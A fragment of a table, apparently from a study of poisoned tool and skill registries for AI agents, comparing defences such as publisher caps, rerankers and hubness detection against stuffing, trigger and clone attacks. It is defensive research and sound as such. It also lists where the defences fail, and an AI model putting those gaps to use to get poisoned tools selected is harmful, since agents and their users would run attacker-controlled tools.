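| Reputation and publisher caps | Inferred: reputation helps where trusted tools compete; caps do not | Inferred: as for stuffing, unless the attacker hijacks a trusted account | Measured on tools: download counts soon outweigh a trigger, if a popular competitor exists | Measured on tools: a cap halves selection if the attacker has one account |
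| Lexical scores and rerankers | Inferred: BM25 limits the gain from repetition | Measured on tools: a large reranker keeps most poisoned skills out of first place | Measured on documents: together cut the hit rate from 85% to 67% | Measured on tools: lexical scores barely help; rerankers untested |
| Hubness detection | Inferred: can find broadly stuffed entries | Inferred: no effect | Inferred: misses a trigger for one request | Inferred: misses clones unless it counts them as a group |
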